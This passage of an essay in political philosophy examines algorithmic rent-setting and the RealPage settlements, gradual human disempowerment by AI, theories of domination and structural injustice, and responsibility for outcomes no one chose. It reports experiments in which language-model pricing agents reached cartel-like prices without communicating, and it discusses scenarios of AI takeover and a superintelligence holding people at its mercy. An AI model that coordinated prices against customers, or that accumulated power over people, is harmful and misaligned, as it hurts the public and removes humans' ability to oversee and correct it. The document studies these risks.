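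In 2024 Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that high prices can arise without a threat of this kind, even when every seller pursues its own profit. Many economists had assumed that high prices required either such a threat or a seller who failed to pursue its own profit. *Too Noisy to Collude* (2025) lists the 2024 work among several studies in which programs reach cartel-like prices without communicating.

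In a simplified version of the idea, one renter each month takes the cheaper of two flats. Landlord B's program sets its price by lottery, at $100 above cost in six months out of ten and $50 above cost in the other four. Landlord A's program finds the price that has paid best. At $49 above cost, A would win the renter every month and earn $49. At $99, A wins in six months out of ten and earns $59.40 a month on average, so the program settles there. B lets its flat in the other four months and earns $20 a month on average. The renter pays $79.40 above cost on average, although constant undercutting would have brought the price close to cost. B's program cannot punish undercutting, because it never reacts to A's price. Landlord B also has a selfish reason to keep the lottery, since A's program would learn to undercut any fixed price.

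A rule against programs that retaliate would therefore miss some high prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a different standard based on what a program could have earned. Roughly, the programs count as competing if, given the prices the others set, none of them would have earned noticeably more by switching from one of its prices to another every time it used that price. B's program fails, because A always asked $99 and B could have let its flat every month for $98. A regulator could apply this standard without proving what anyone intended. But B's owner could fairly answer that if he had asked $98, A's program would soon have cut its price to $97.

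It is uncertain how often this happens outside such examples. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested a common class of programs that learn only from the results of their own prices. Lasting high prices were rare and appeared mainly when a few sellers used identical programs. The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues, cited by Doane and colleagues, found that margins rose by about 28 percent in markets with only two stations, when both adopted pricing software.

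Newer experiments use language models, which do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. However, Doane and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Jussi Keppo and colleagues, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, among the evidence that coordination breaks down when firms differ modestly in patience, data or software. This suggests that variety among programs protects customers, much as it protects jobseekers from a shared mistake in hiring.

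The same point applies when firms buy different programs that make similar errors. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) uses a model with two firms and two prices to study correlated errors in the firms' predictions about customers. If both firms wrongly predict that a customer will pay the high price, she gains nothing by going to the competitor.

People can also coordinate by following a program's recommendations. In a market experiment, *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) gave participants biased recommendations about how much to produce. They coordinated on the advice and kept to it, though they could not communicate. The experiment is closer to RealPage's business than a contest between two learning programs is, because RealPage's clients were human managers who received recommendations and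 mostly accepted them.

### Settlements without a verdict

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement on 24 November 2025. Its main terms restrict what the software can do:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may use only the property owner's own private data and public information, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on private data from other landlords only if the data are at least twelve months old and do not come from active leases.
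- Existing models may not use private data to distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models may not distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.
- RealPage may not stop landlords from overriding a recommendation. Landlords must set their own conditions for automatic acceptance, and any limit on rent changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- RealPage may not survey landlords for private data or lead discussions among them about pricing strategy. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, with a possible extension of eighteen months.

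The settlement involved no financial penalty and no admission of wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*; WSOC-TV). The states that had joined the case did not drop their own claims, and in September they asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had left them nothing to sue over (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

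The landlords have mostly settled separately. LivCor, for example, reached a federal settlement in December 2025 and then one with nine states. Under the Colorado Attorney General's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal with Prejudice* (2026), LivCor pays the states $7 million. In those states, its own pricing software may not use other companies' private data or pool rents from buildings that belong to different owners. LivCor may use RealPage's products if they comply with the federal settlement. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported that the court entered the judgment in June. The judgment contains no finding of wrongdoing by LivCor and states that the $7 million "is not a penalty".

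Renters brought their own case in Tennessee against RealPage and about fifty owners and managers. The court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented directly from landlords using RealPage's products at any time between October 2018 and November 2025. The sum equals about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate implies. In July the judge barred five attorneys general from claiming damages for their residents, because the settlements already covered those residents. The attorneys general may still seek fines and court orders (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

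So plaintiffs have accused particular agents, but no court has found any of them guilty. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and the government argued that RealPage's contracts with each landlord were such agreements. The Tennessee court accepted that the renters had described coordination among competitors. But it chose to weigh the practice's harms against its benefits rather than treat it as automatically illegal, the way courts treat an ordinary cartel. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists the court's reasons: the landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly, and had not handed their decisions over to the algorithm completely, and nothing enforced the arrangement.

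### Who dominates the tenant?

RealPage is the most obvious candidate for the agent that dominates tenants. As a company, it counts as an agent on Pettit's account. Before the settlement, it could change the guardrails or the way its models estimated demand, which would alter the recommended rent in thousands of buildings. Tenants had no say in this. But RealPage could not itself charge tenants, and its clients rejected some of its recommendations.

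RealPage's power also varied greatly from place to place. In the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim studied, pricing software covered less than 3 percent of the flats in some districts and 69 percent or more in others. A tenant could escape RealPage by moving down the street where coverage was low, but where it was high, the next landlord might well follow the same recommendations. It is reasonable to say that RealPage had some dominating power over tenants in the high-coverage districts, especially if landlords accepted its rents automatically, but not that it dominated American renters in general.

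The landlords together are harder to classify, because they might be either a group agent or what Pettit calls a mere multitude. RealPage's software may have acted as a cartel's committee would, in that it collected the members' information, calculated a profitable policy and gave each member its part. If the landlords understood this and relied on one another to follow the recommendations, they were close to being a group agent, even if they never met. If the high recommendations came from a bad estimate of demand, the landlords had no common purpose and were a multitude. A tenant would pay the same extra $25 in either case, and the statistical test cannot distinguish the two. The lack of direct communication or enforcement, among other facts, made the Tennessee court hesitate, and much the same facts would make Pettit hesitate.

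The agent-based account does better if it starts with the tenant's own landlord. He can raise her rent when the lease ends, and moving is expensive. Pettit relies partly on competition to limit such power. When a landlord's rivals price as if they were his partners, her threat to leave gives her less leverage, and he has less reason to consider her interests. On this reading, her landlord dominates her, and RealPage and its other clients help him do so. She would have a complaint even in a recession, when the software recommends lower rents, just as a slave has a complaint even if the master is kind. The account is weaker for someone still looking for a flat. An advertised rent is an offer, which Pettit does not usually count as interference, so the flat-hunter is in the same position as the jobseeker whom nobody has hired.

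If landlords coordinated, the market is a poor candidate for what dominates tenants. Joint pricing frees landlords from some of the competitive pressure that, for Roberts, dominates owners as well as workers. A landlord who accepts an inflated recommendation cannot say his competitors forced him to, since the higher rent is profitable only because they are not undercutting him. Roberts's account fits the software's other effect, which is to make rents follow demand more quickly. A tenant whose rent rises because a new employer has come to town faces a pressure that neither her landlord nor RealPage created.

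### If every program were independent and lawful

Even if the settlement works perfectly, rents might end up above the competitive level, as they did in the two examples with learning programs. Each landlord would use a program that relies only on his own records and public prices, and no landlords would coordinate. The part of the Sherman Act that forbids restrictive agreements would not apply, because there would be no agreement. Pettit and Lovett could not identify a dominator behind the general level of rents either, since each landlord would control only his own rents.

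O'Shea's definition fits this case better. If a tenant needs a home to live as an equal citizen, the landlords' separate decisions together determine whether she can, even though none of them intends the result. But the landlords would have less excuse than participants in most examples of structural injustice or domination, because once people know what the programs do, leaving them in place is also a decision. An owner who learns that his program keeps rents high can replace it, and a legislature can forbid certain programs. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have already banned software like RealPage's, and RealPage is challenging a similar ban in New York.

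Independent rent-setting programs would do little about the housing shortage, which the Council of Economic Advisers called the root cause of high costs. If coordination added $25 a month to Sandy's rent, ending it would reduce her three-month deposit by about $75, and she still could not pay the rest. Most of what shuts her out would remain in a market without RealPage or collusion. This supports Young's claim that she suffers a structural injustice, because punishing every price-fixer in the city would not make the flat affordable.

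It is less clear that the shortage dominates Sandy. Gourevitch's argument about workers seems to carry over, because she can turn down any particular landlord but not all of them. But a boss directs much of a worker's day, whereas a landlord's power over a tenant depends heavily on the law. If Sandy's landlord can evict her without giving a reason and raise the rent as he likes, the shortage pushes her into a relationship in which he will dominate her. If the law gives her a secure lease and limits rent increases, he may have very little power over her, however few flats there are. Secure leases would not help people who cannot find a flat at all, and those people would still have a serious complaint about the lack of housing.

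## Gradual disempowerment as a test of both theories

Landlords who used RealPage's software gained from higher rents, whether or not anyone had planned them. Some AI researchers fear gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. They think it could eventually leave nearly everyone worse off, including the companies and governments that drive it. People disagree about how likely this forecast is to come true, but it is a hard case for theories of structural injustice and domination, which usually contrast the people who lose with others who gain or rule.

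### From structural risk to gradual disempowerment

Researchers used to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, such as a criminal faking someone's voice, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misjudging the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this leaves out structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the incentives of the people around it. Their historical example is the disputed theory that Europe's railways helped turn a crisis into the First World War. The railways ran on interlocking timetables, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and completely. If the theory is right, the railways did great harm while working as their builders intended.

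To tell whether a risk is structural, one can ask whether it would change much if a single person behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, but a structural risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. One structural harm they mention is that AI might make it increasingly attractive to replace workers with machines.

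The word "structural" can excuse too much. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that it suggests no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. But in one of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples, the pressure on a group of engineers helps to explain their decision without excusing it. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman even though it had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

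*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* connects the idea with what Andrew Critch called a "robust agent-agnostic process", roughly one that would end in much the same way whichever agents took part. In 2023 Critch and Stuart Russell described companies that automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other automated companies, until together they no longer need people as workers or customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extended this story to culture and government.

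### Why institutions serve people they need

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more but is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen a society without it.

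A government needs tax revenue, officials to apply the law, and soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income, need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing could ignore almost all of its citizens.

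The economy similarly depends on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms produce what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI does the work, less of the money will reach workers, and firms will have less reason to cater to them. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose to faster rivals. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate.

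Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such beliefs without human followers.

Using one institution to repair another may also backfire. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government taxes AI to pay everyone an income. People would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden.

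"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Being needed has often been less safe than the argument implies. Slaveholders needed the people they enslaved, and clothing brands need seamstresses. Dependence can give powerful people a reason to coerce others as well as to please them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on human labour, but argue that this reliance always left people some influence and limited how badly a lasting system could treat them. This claim is more modest and more plausible. People who are needed can threaten to strike or refuse orders, which is often dangerous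 but isn't an option for people nobody needs.

### Ten organisations in a trap

Suppose ten organisations could each gain 3 units of benefit by replacing their staff with AI. Each replacement also slightly reduces people's influence over the economy and the state. This leaves every organisation 0.5 units worse off, including the one that made the change, because the people who run it lose influence too.

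An organisation that replaces its staff gains 3 and bears only 0.5 of the cost it causes. It is therefore 2.5 better off than if it had kept them, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten replace their staff, each gains 3 and loses 10 × 0.5, or 5, and ends at minus 2. The results on the way there are uneven:

| Organisations that have replaced their staff | Result for each of them | Result for each of the others |
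|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | −2 | None left |

Even the first replacement leaves the group worse off, because it brings in 3 and costs 5 in total. The early adopters stay ahead of where they started until the sixth replacement, which reduces their net gain to zero. By the time they have reason to regret the change, most of the others have made it too, and an organisation that rehired its staff while the others did not would lose another 2.5.

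An agreement could help even if some organisations refused to join. If seven kept their staff while three replaced theirs, each of the seven would end at minus 1.5, which is better than the minus 2 they would get without an agreement. The three outsiders would each end at plus 1.5, so they would have no reason to join. An agreement among only six would leave its members no better off, at minus 2. A tax of more than 2.5 on each replacement would stop all ten, if somebody could collect it from all of them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that nobody could do this internationally. If only some countries limit replacement, the strongest economies may be those where people have lost the most influence.

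The result depends heavily on how much harm the lost influence does. If each replacement did only 0.2 of harm to every organisation, all ten could replace their staff and each would end at plus 1. The trap exists only if the harm is above 0.3. Nobody has measured anything like this harm in the real world, and people who disagree about gradual disempowerment partly disagree about how large it is.

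### Domination or failed coordination

On Pettit's account, the ten organisations are a mere multitude and do not dominate one another. In a 2018 article on gun control, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt gave a reason to doubt this kind of verdict, arguing that people can dominate each other even if they are equally powerful. If everyone in a town carries a gun, each person is at the mercy of all the others. If a few people have no gun, arming them would make power more equal without making anyone free. The better remedy is to reduce the power that everyone has.

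The ten organisations resemble Schmidt's gun owners in that each can harm the rest without their permission, none is superior, and a rule restraining them all would help. But a gun owner can pick a victim, so his neighbours have reason to keep him happy. An organisation that replaces its staff does the same small harm to everyone and can't spare its friends, so there is no point in flattering it. It is more like one of many drivers polluting a city. Mutual domination is possible, but this trap looks more like failed coordination.

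One way to tell the two apart is to ask who would vote for a rule against replacing staff. All ten organisations would, because each would end at zero instead of minus 2, and they lack only a way to make the rule binding.

Suppose each replacement still does 5 units of damage, but 4 fall on the public and each of the ten organisations bears only 0.1. When all ten have replaced their staff, each organisation is 2 better off and the public has lost 40. The organisations would therefore vote against the rule. If they could block it and the public could not overrule them, republicans could call the public dominated. If the organisations lobbied together, Pettit could even identify them as the dominators.

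The first kind of case may turn into the second. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion. An organisation that previously just couldn't stop the process would then be helping to protect it.

### Whether someone has to gain

Under Young's 1990 definition of domination, institutions dominate people by keeping them from deciding the conditions of their lives. Gradual disempowerment easily meets this definition. Her 2011 definition of structural injustice also requires that the same process give other people power or opportunity. When the public bears most of the harm, the organisations gain, so gradual disempowerment meets this definition too.

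It fits the original trap only for a time. When five organisations have replaced their staff, each is ahead by 0.5 and each of the other five has lost 2.5. When all ten have done so, nobody is ahead, so the 2011 definition, read literally, implies that the injustice ends when the damage is greatest.

Young could reply that earlier gains still count, since people who profit from automation today might leave their grandchildren with little say over anything. This is a reasonable extension of her view. But it would be simpler to say that other people's gains help to identify unjust deprivation, while people have a complaint whenever none of them can change the rules they live under, even if nobody profits.

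It is uncertain whether anyone would gain in the long run. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that economic power could become concentrated among the owners of AI, who could turn it into political power. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that the owners would keep that power. They cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

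Roberts's account fits a process that constrains the powerful too, since a director who wants to keep her staff may have to replace them when her rivals cut costs. The over-generalization problem is also less serious here, because Roberts can say that people would have less influence than they have now without describing an economy free of market pressure. But in his theory, the pressure comes from many other people's decisions about what to buy and sell. If AI systems made most of those decisions, he would have to explain how the result could still be domination of people by people.

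Gädeke's account applies only where there is a hierarchy of status. If everyone lost influence equally, no group of people would rank below another, and it is hard to see whom the norms would empower. Her account would apply if the losses followed existing inequalities, for example if people without savings lost influence first. It might also apply if people came to regard human judgement as inferior. Kulveit and colleagues imagine governments treating human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk. An official whose objections were dismissed because she was human would have lost standing, but it would be odd to call the software her social superior unless people also gave it a status of its own.

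### Cordelli on control over the future

In 2025 the political theorist Chiara Cordelli gave a different account of what is wrong with capitalism. She argues that owning machines or savings does not by itself give anyone power over workers, because production also depends on whether investors expect future profits. In 2019, for example, investors valued the ride-hailing company Lyft at $15 billion, although it was making large losses and did not own its cars. Investors' expectations largely determine what a society builds, yet no investor controls them. Cordelli doubts that a market can dominate people, since it has no will. She thinks the wrong is alienation, by which she means that citizens lose collective control over their future and cannot recognise their society as something they have made.

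She illustrates it with a machine that makes the main decisions in a person's life, such as which career to follow and whether to have children. The machine is reliable, its reasoning is open to inspection, and the person could reasonably accept its choices. Something is still wrong, because the person has not shaped her life and can't see it as her own.

This explains relative disempowerment better than any theory of domination does. A country could be rich and peaceful, with nobody poor or afraid, while AI systems plan investment, draft the laws and run the public services well. Its citizens might have no master to placate. Cordelli could still say what they had lost, without having to show that anyone else had gained it.

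Her view has two difficulties. First, by her own account, citizens under capitalism already lack this control, so AI would only make it harder to gain. Second, her remedy, democratic planning of investment, could face the same pressure to rely on AI as other institutions, because planners who did so might outperform those who did not. She could answer that citizens who delegate decisions are still in charge if they can take those decisions back. That is a good answer, but it depends on whether they would still have the knowledge and power to do so.

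### Sparrow's benevolent master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow also thinks that people could lose something essential even if AI behaves well, but he argues from the agent-based account. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers hope to ensure that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, would be friendly. Sparrow replies that people living under a friendly superintelligence would still be its pets.

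Sparrow's argument is Pettit's argument about the kindly slaveholder on a larger scale. A friendly superintelligence might ask people what they want and do it, but they would still live at its mercy if it could stop whenever it liked and nobody could resist. Sparrow concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might produce such a system.

Designers might try to make the machine incapable of wanting to harm anyone. Sparrow doubts that they could, and he is unsure whether a machine limited in this way would still be a genuine agent. His doubt shows how much the argument relies on an agent who could choose differently. Gradual disempowerment requires no such agent, because thousands of separate programs could bring it about while each did what its owner asked. Making every program friendly to its owner would not stop the organisations in the trap from replacing their staff.

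Bales distinguishes three losses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the means to build good lives, such as food, shelter and friendships. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Sparrow's pets suffer domination and probably disenfranchisement, but they may live comfortably. People in the rich, peaceful country suffer disenfranchisement and perhaps nothing else. Sparrow and Cordelli can therefore both be right, because they object to different losses and either loss can occur without the other.

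The agent-based account would still be useful as long as companies or governments controlled the programs. They could be masters in the way Uber is, since they could change the rules and chose not to. The account would stop working only if competition, or their own dependence on AI, left them unable to change the rules.

### Has the process begun?

An early sign would be that employers need fewer people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that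 the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

The 1.5 million figure assumes that an old trend would have continued through the pandemic, and the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the gap. A smaller finding is more directly linked to AI. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level posts' share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, but the share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reported that the group had more than $500 million for new forms of education and training, and that its partners included Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

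Payroll records give firmer evidence about young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent in relative terms, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole firms, so a general cut in hiring at struggling companies cannot easily explain the difference. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work rather than helping someone do it.

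Some evidence points the other way. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment. Real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the occupations that used AI most, and the worst-paid workers lost most. The study examined whole occupations, so stable employment among older workers could hide a fall among the young. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and recruitment leaders. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 percent said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025 and 13 percent said it fell. These percentages count employers, not jobs, so deep cuts at a few large companies would barely affect them.

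Forecasts are no more settled. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers may have to change occupations.

These studies make it likely that AI has reduced demand for some young office workers, but they do not show that employers need people less in general. They also measure jobs and pay, which are only indirect signs of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. People could lose influence even if employment did not fall. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers with AI assistants will probably compete with unassisted workers before AI competes with people directly. If the assisted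 workers win but let the software's priorities replace their own, important work could drift away from human values even though people still do it.

The finding that employers are not hiring matters for the theories even if AI explains only part of it. A dismissed worker can confront a former employer and may have a union, but someone no company ever hired cannot strike and is in much the same position as Sandy after the mall closed. The agent-based account applies least well to the people who are losing bargaining power this way.

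### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in the scenario moves towards disaster without resisting. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the movements, conflicts and changes of mind that have redirected earlier technologies. People might react strongly to the expectation of powerful AI long before it arrives.

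This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check. But they mostly explain how such checks could fail and say little about when resistance succeeds. Some resistance has already led to laws, such as the city bans on rent-setting software and the European Union's directive on app-based work. Jedlička argues that the future could branch in many ways, not that resistance would always win. This is a good reason to doubt any single path, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

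*Memetic Capture* (2026) replies that people may not notice a loss of cultural influence, because culture shapes the preferences they use to judge it. Someone who grew up with AI companions might never miss the friendships that her grandparents valued. This could happen, but the argument is hard to test because its proponents can treat people's contentment as a sign of the problem. The paper accepts that the argument has limits, since people can in principle recognise economic and political losses. For example, a graduate who has sent out two hundred job applications can tell that something has changed.

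Another objection is that people could share the wealth from AI and keep their votes. The evidence from oil states is mixed. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state has long used oil money to provide jobs and services. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a state's income does not determine how it treats its citizens, and that institutions built before the money arrives can last. It also supports the paper's advice to pass such a tax while governments still need their citizens' support.

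How the money is spent may matter too. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, who wants to use the revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. He argues that workers get better pay and conditions when employers compete for them. His proposal would also preserve some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose, because nurses and teachers can cause disruption by striking in a way that people living on a state payment cannot. But that leverage would last only while AI could not do those jobs acceptably or voters insisted that people do them.

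The thesis is weakest in its claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it, and that dependence alone amounts to neither. A city depends completely on its water company but can replace the managers. In the example of the ten organisations, the loss can be reversed as long as enough of them can agree to rehire. Reversing it would become harder if nobody had trained for the old jobs in the meantime, and harder still if the organisations that had gained most could block an agreement.

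## Who is responsible for an outcome no one chose

If ten organisations all replace their staff with AI and everyone ends up worse off, people will want to know who should have stopped it. Philosophers who write about responsibility for AI usually begin with a smaller case, in which one machine does something harmful and nobody seems to be at fault.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

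In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings in use and that nobody could have predicted what it would do.

People normally hold the operator of a machine responsible if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Responsibility depends on control, and the operator knows what he is controlling from a manual or common knowledge. If a machine keeps learning, he can no longer rely on that knowledge to control it. If it learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works and don't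 mean it was badly built. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He called this the responsibility gap, and thought society could avoid it only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

The gap is often narrower than it looks. Matthias himself accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The developer of the hospital software could not foresee each patient's score, but it knew the program predicted cost. Uber's managers can be held responsible for how the app sets pay without knowing what it will offer a particular driver.

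The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* credits Dennis Thompson, a political theorist writing about government officials, as one of the first to state it. AI often involves several firms, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) asks how the contracts and markets that connect them help or prevent redress. The question is relevant to Mary Louis, the rejected tenant, because the property manager and the scoring firm each said the decision was not theirs to change.

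Unlike a refused tenancy, a slow, general process has no date, no victim and no short list of people who might be responsible, and better records would not change that. There is no responsibility gap in the example of the ten organisations, because each knows what it is doing, chooses to do it and can trace the effects. But none can prevent the outcome alone, and asking whom to blame for a particular replacement would not show how to stop the rest.

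Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart, whom "Moral distance" cites, also describe a forward-looking problem of many hands, in which people need to act together but nobody has settled who should do what. This problem is much closer to the difficulty with gradual disempowerment, and to the one Young's social connection model addresses.

### Extending responsibility beyond engineers

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, apply Young's model to biased AI. They say AI bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. An engineer who tests only the algorithm will therefore miss much of this bias.

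Some of the bias arises before anyone writes code. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects White people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are about equally severe, but research funding per patient is 3.4 times as high for cystic fibrosis. Developers of medical AI also need large collections of digital records, which are more common in rich countries. Their tools may be accurate and useful but still help the patients who were already best served.

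Lin and Chen conclude that nearly everyone in the social structure shares responsibility for AI bias, including chief executives, engineers, governments and ordinary people who use AI services or leave the decisions to others. They warn that relying on technology companies to fix the problem would give a small group even more unearned power. These responsibilities are not equal, so they use Young's four grounds to decide who should do what. They also recommend the philosopher Robin Zheng's proposal that people ask what their social roles require. For example, a scholar might study how AI interacts with other causes of inequality, and a legislator might design institutions that make reform easier.

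The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that people affected by AI are entitled to demand reasons from those who use it. Lin and Chen reply that ordinary people can also help decide whether anyone should develop a system at all. This is true of organised, well-informed people, but a patient ranked too low by hospital software may not know the software exists.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that being responsible includes being ready to justify one's actions to the people they affect. She takes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel the idea that everyone who can take part in public argument shares a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them and make sure that somebody deals with them. People have this responsibility even before they are given a particular task. It also covers the rules themselves, so citizens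 should ask whether the European Union's AI Act strikes the right balance between basic rights and innovation.

Buddeberg's main example is the people who label data for AI companies, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. Drawing on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, she describes short contracts, very long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. These conditions closely resemble those of Young's garment workers. Shoppers knew that somebody had sewn their shirts, but few users of AI know how much human labour it requires, and companies deliberately hide it. A duty to discover problems is useful here because people cannot organise against conditions they do not know about.

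It is less clear where the discussion should take place. Buddeberg says the largest AI companies increasingly control public debate through social media. People would then be debating the companies' power on the companies' own platforms. She replies that the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That may be right, but the duty would be easier to carry out if people also had somewhere else to meet.

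### Browne on harm that nobody can trace

In *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), the political theorist Jude Browne suggests turning to public bodies that have regulatory powers and include lay members. Part of their work would be to speculate about a technology's effects on society before anyone can trace a particular harm. Browne discusses the authority that regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain, and the Irish Citizens' Assembly that considered the country's ban on abortion.

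Browne gives this work to a public body because liability has limits. *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice*, her chapter in the 2024 collection, defines structural injustice more strictly than Young did, as injustice that nobody can trace to a particular person, group or institution. Her invented example is Rosa, who rents a house in the London suburbs because she works in the centre. Rosa's rent is one of many that help to keep housing expensive, and some people in the city are homeless. Browne thinks Rosa is not at fault if she does nothing about this except vote for councillors who promise to help, because otherwise she would also be at fault for thousands of other injustices to which she is connected in the same way. Instead, Rosa has an "imperfect" responsibility. Like someone with a duty to give to charity, she ought to do something but can decide which causes to help and how.

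People can discover a harm's causes long after it begins. Browne quotes the broadcaster David Attenborough, who said in 2019 that fifty years earlier people had not known they were changing the climate. Once scientists had traced the damage, people could criticise one another for adding to it, and legislatures could ban some of the causes. Browne thinks that machine learning may reveal other such connections, but that handing decisions to neural networks may also hide them. Uber's app did both, because its new pricing made drivers' pay harder to predict, but the company's records let Binns and colleagues measure what had changed.

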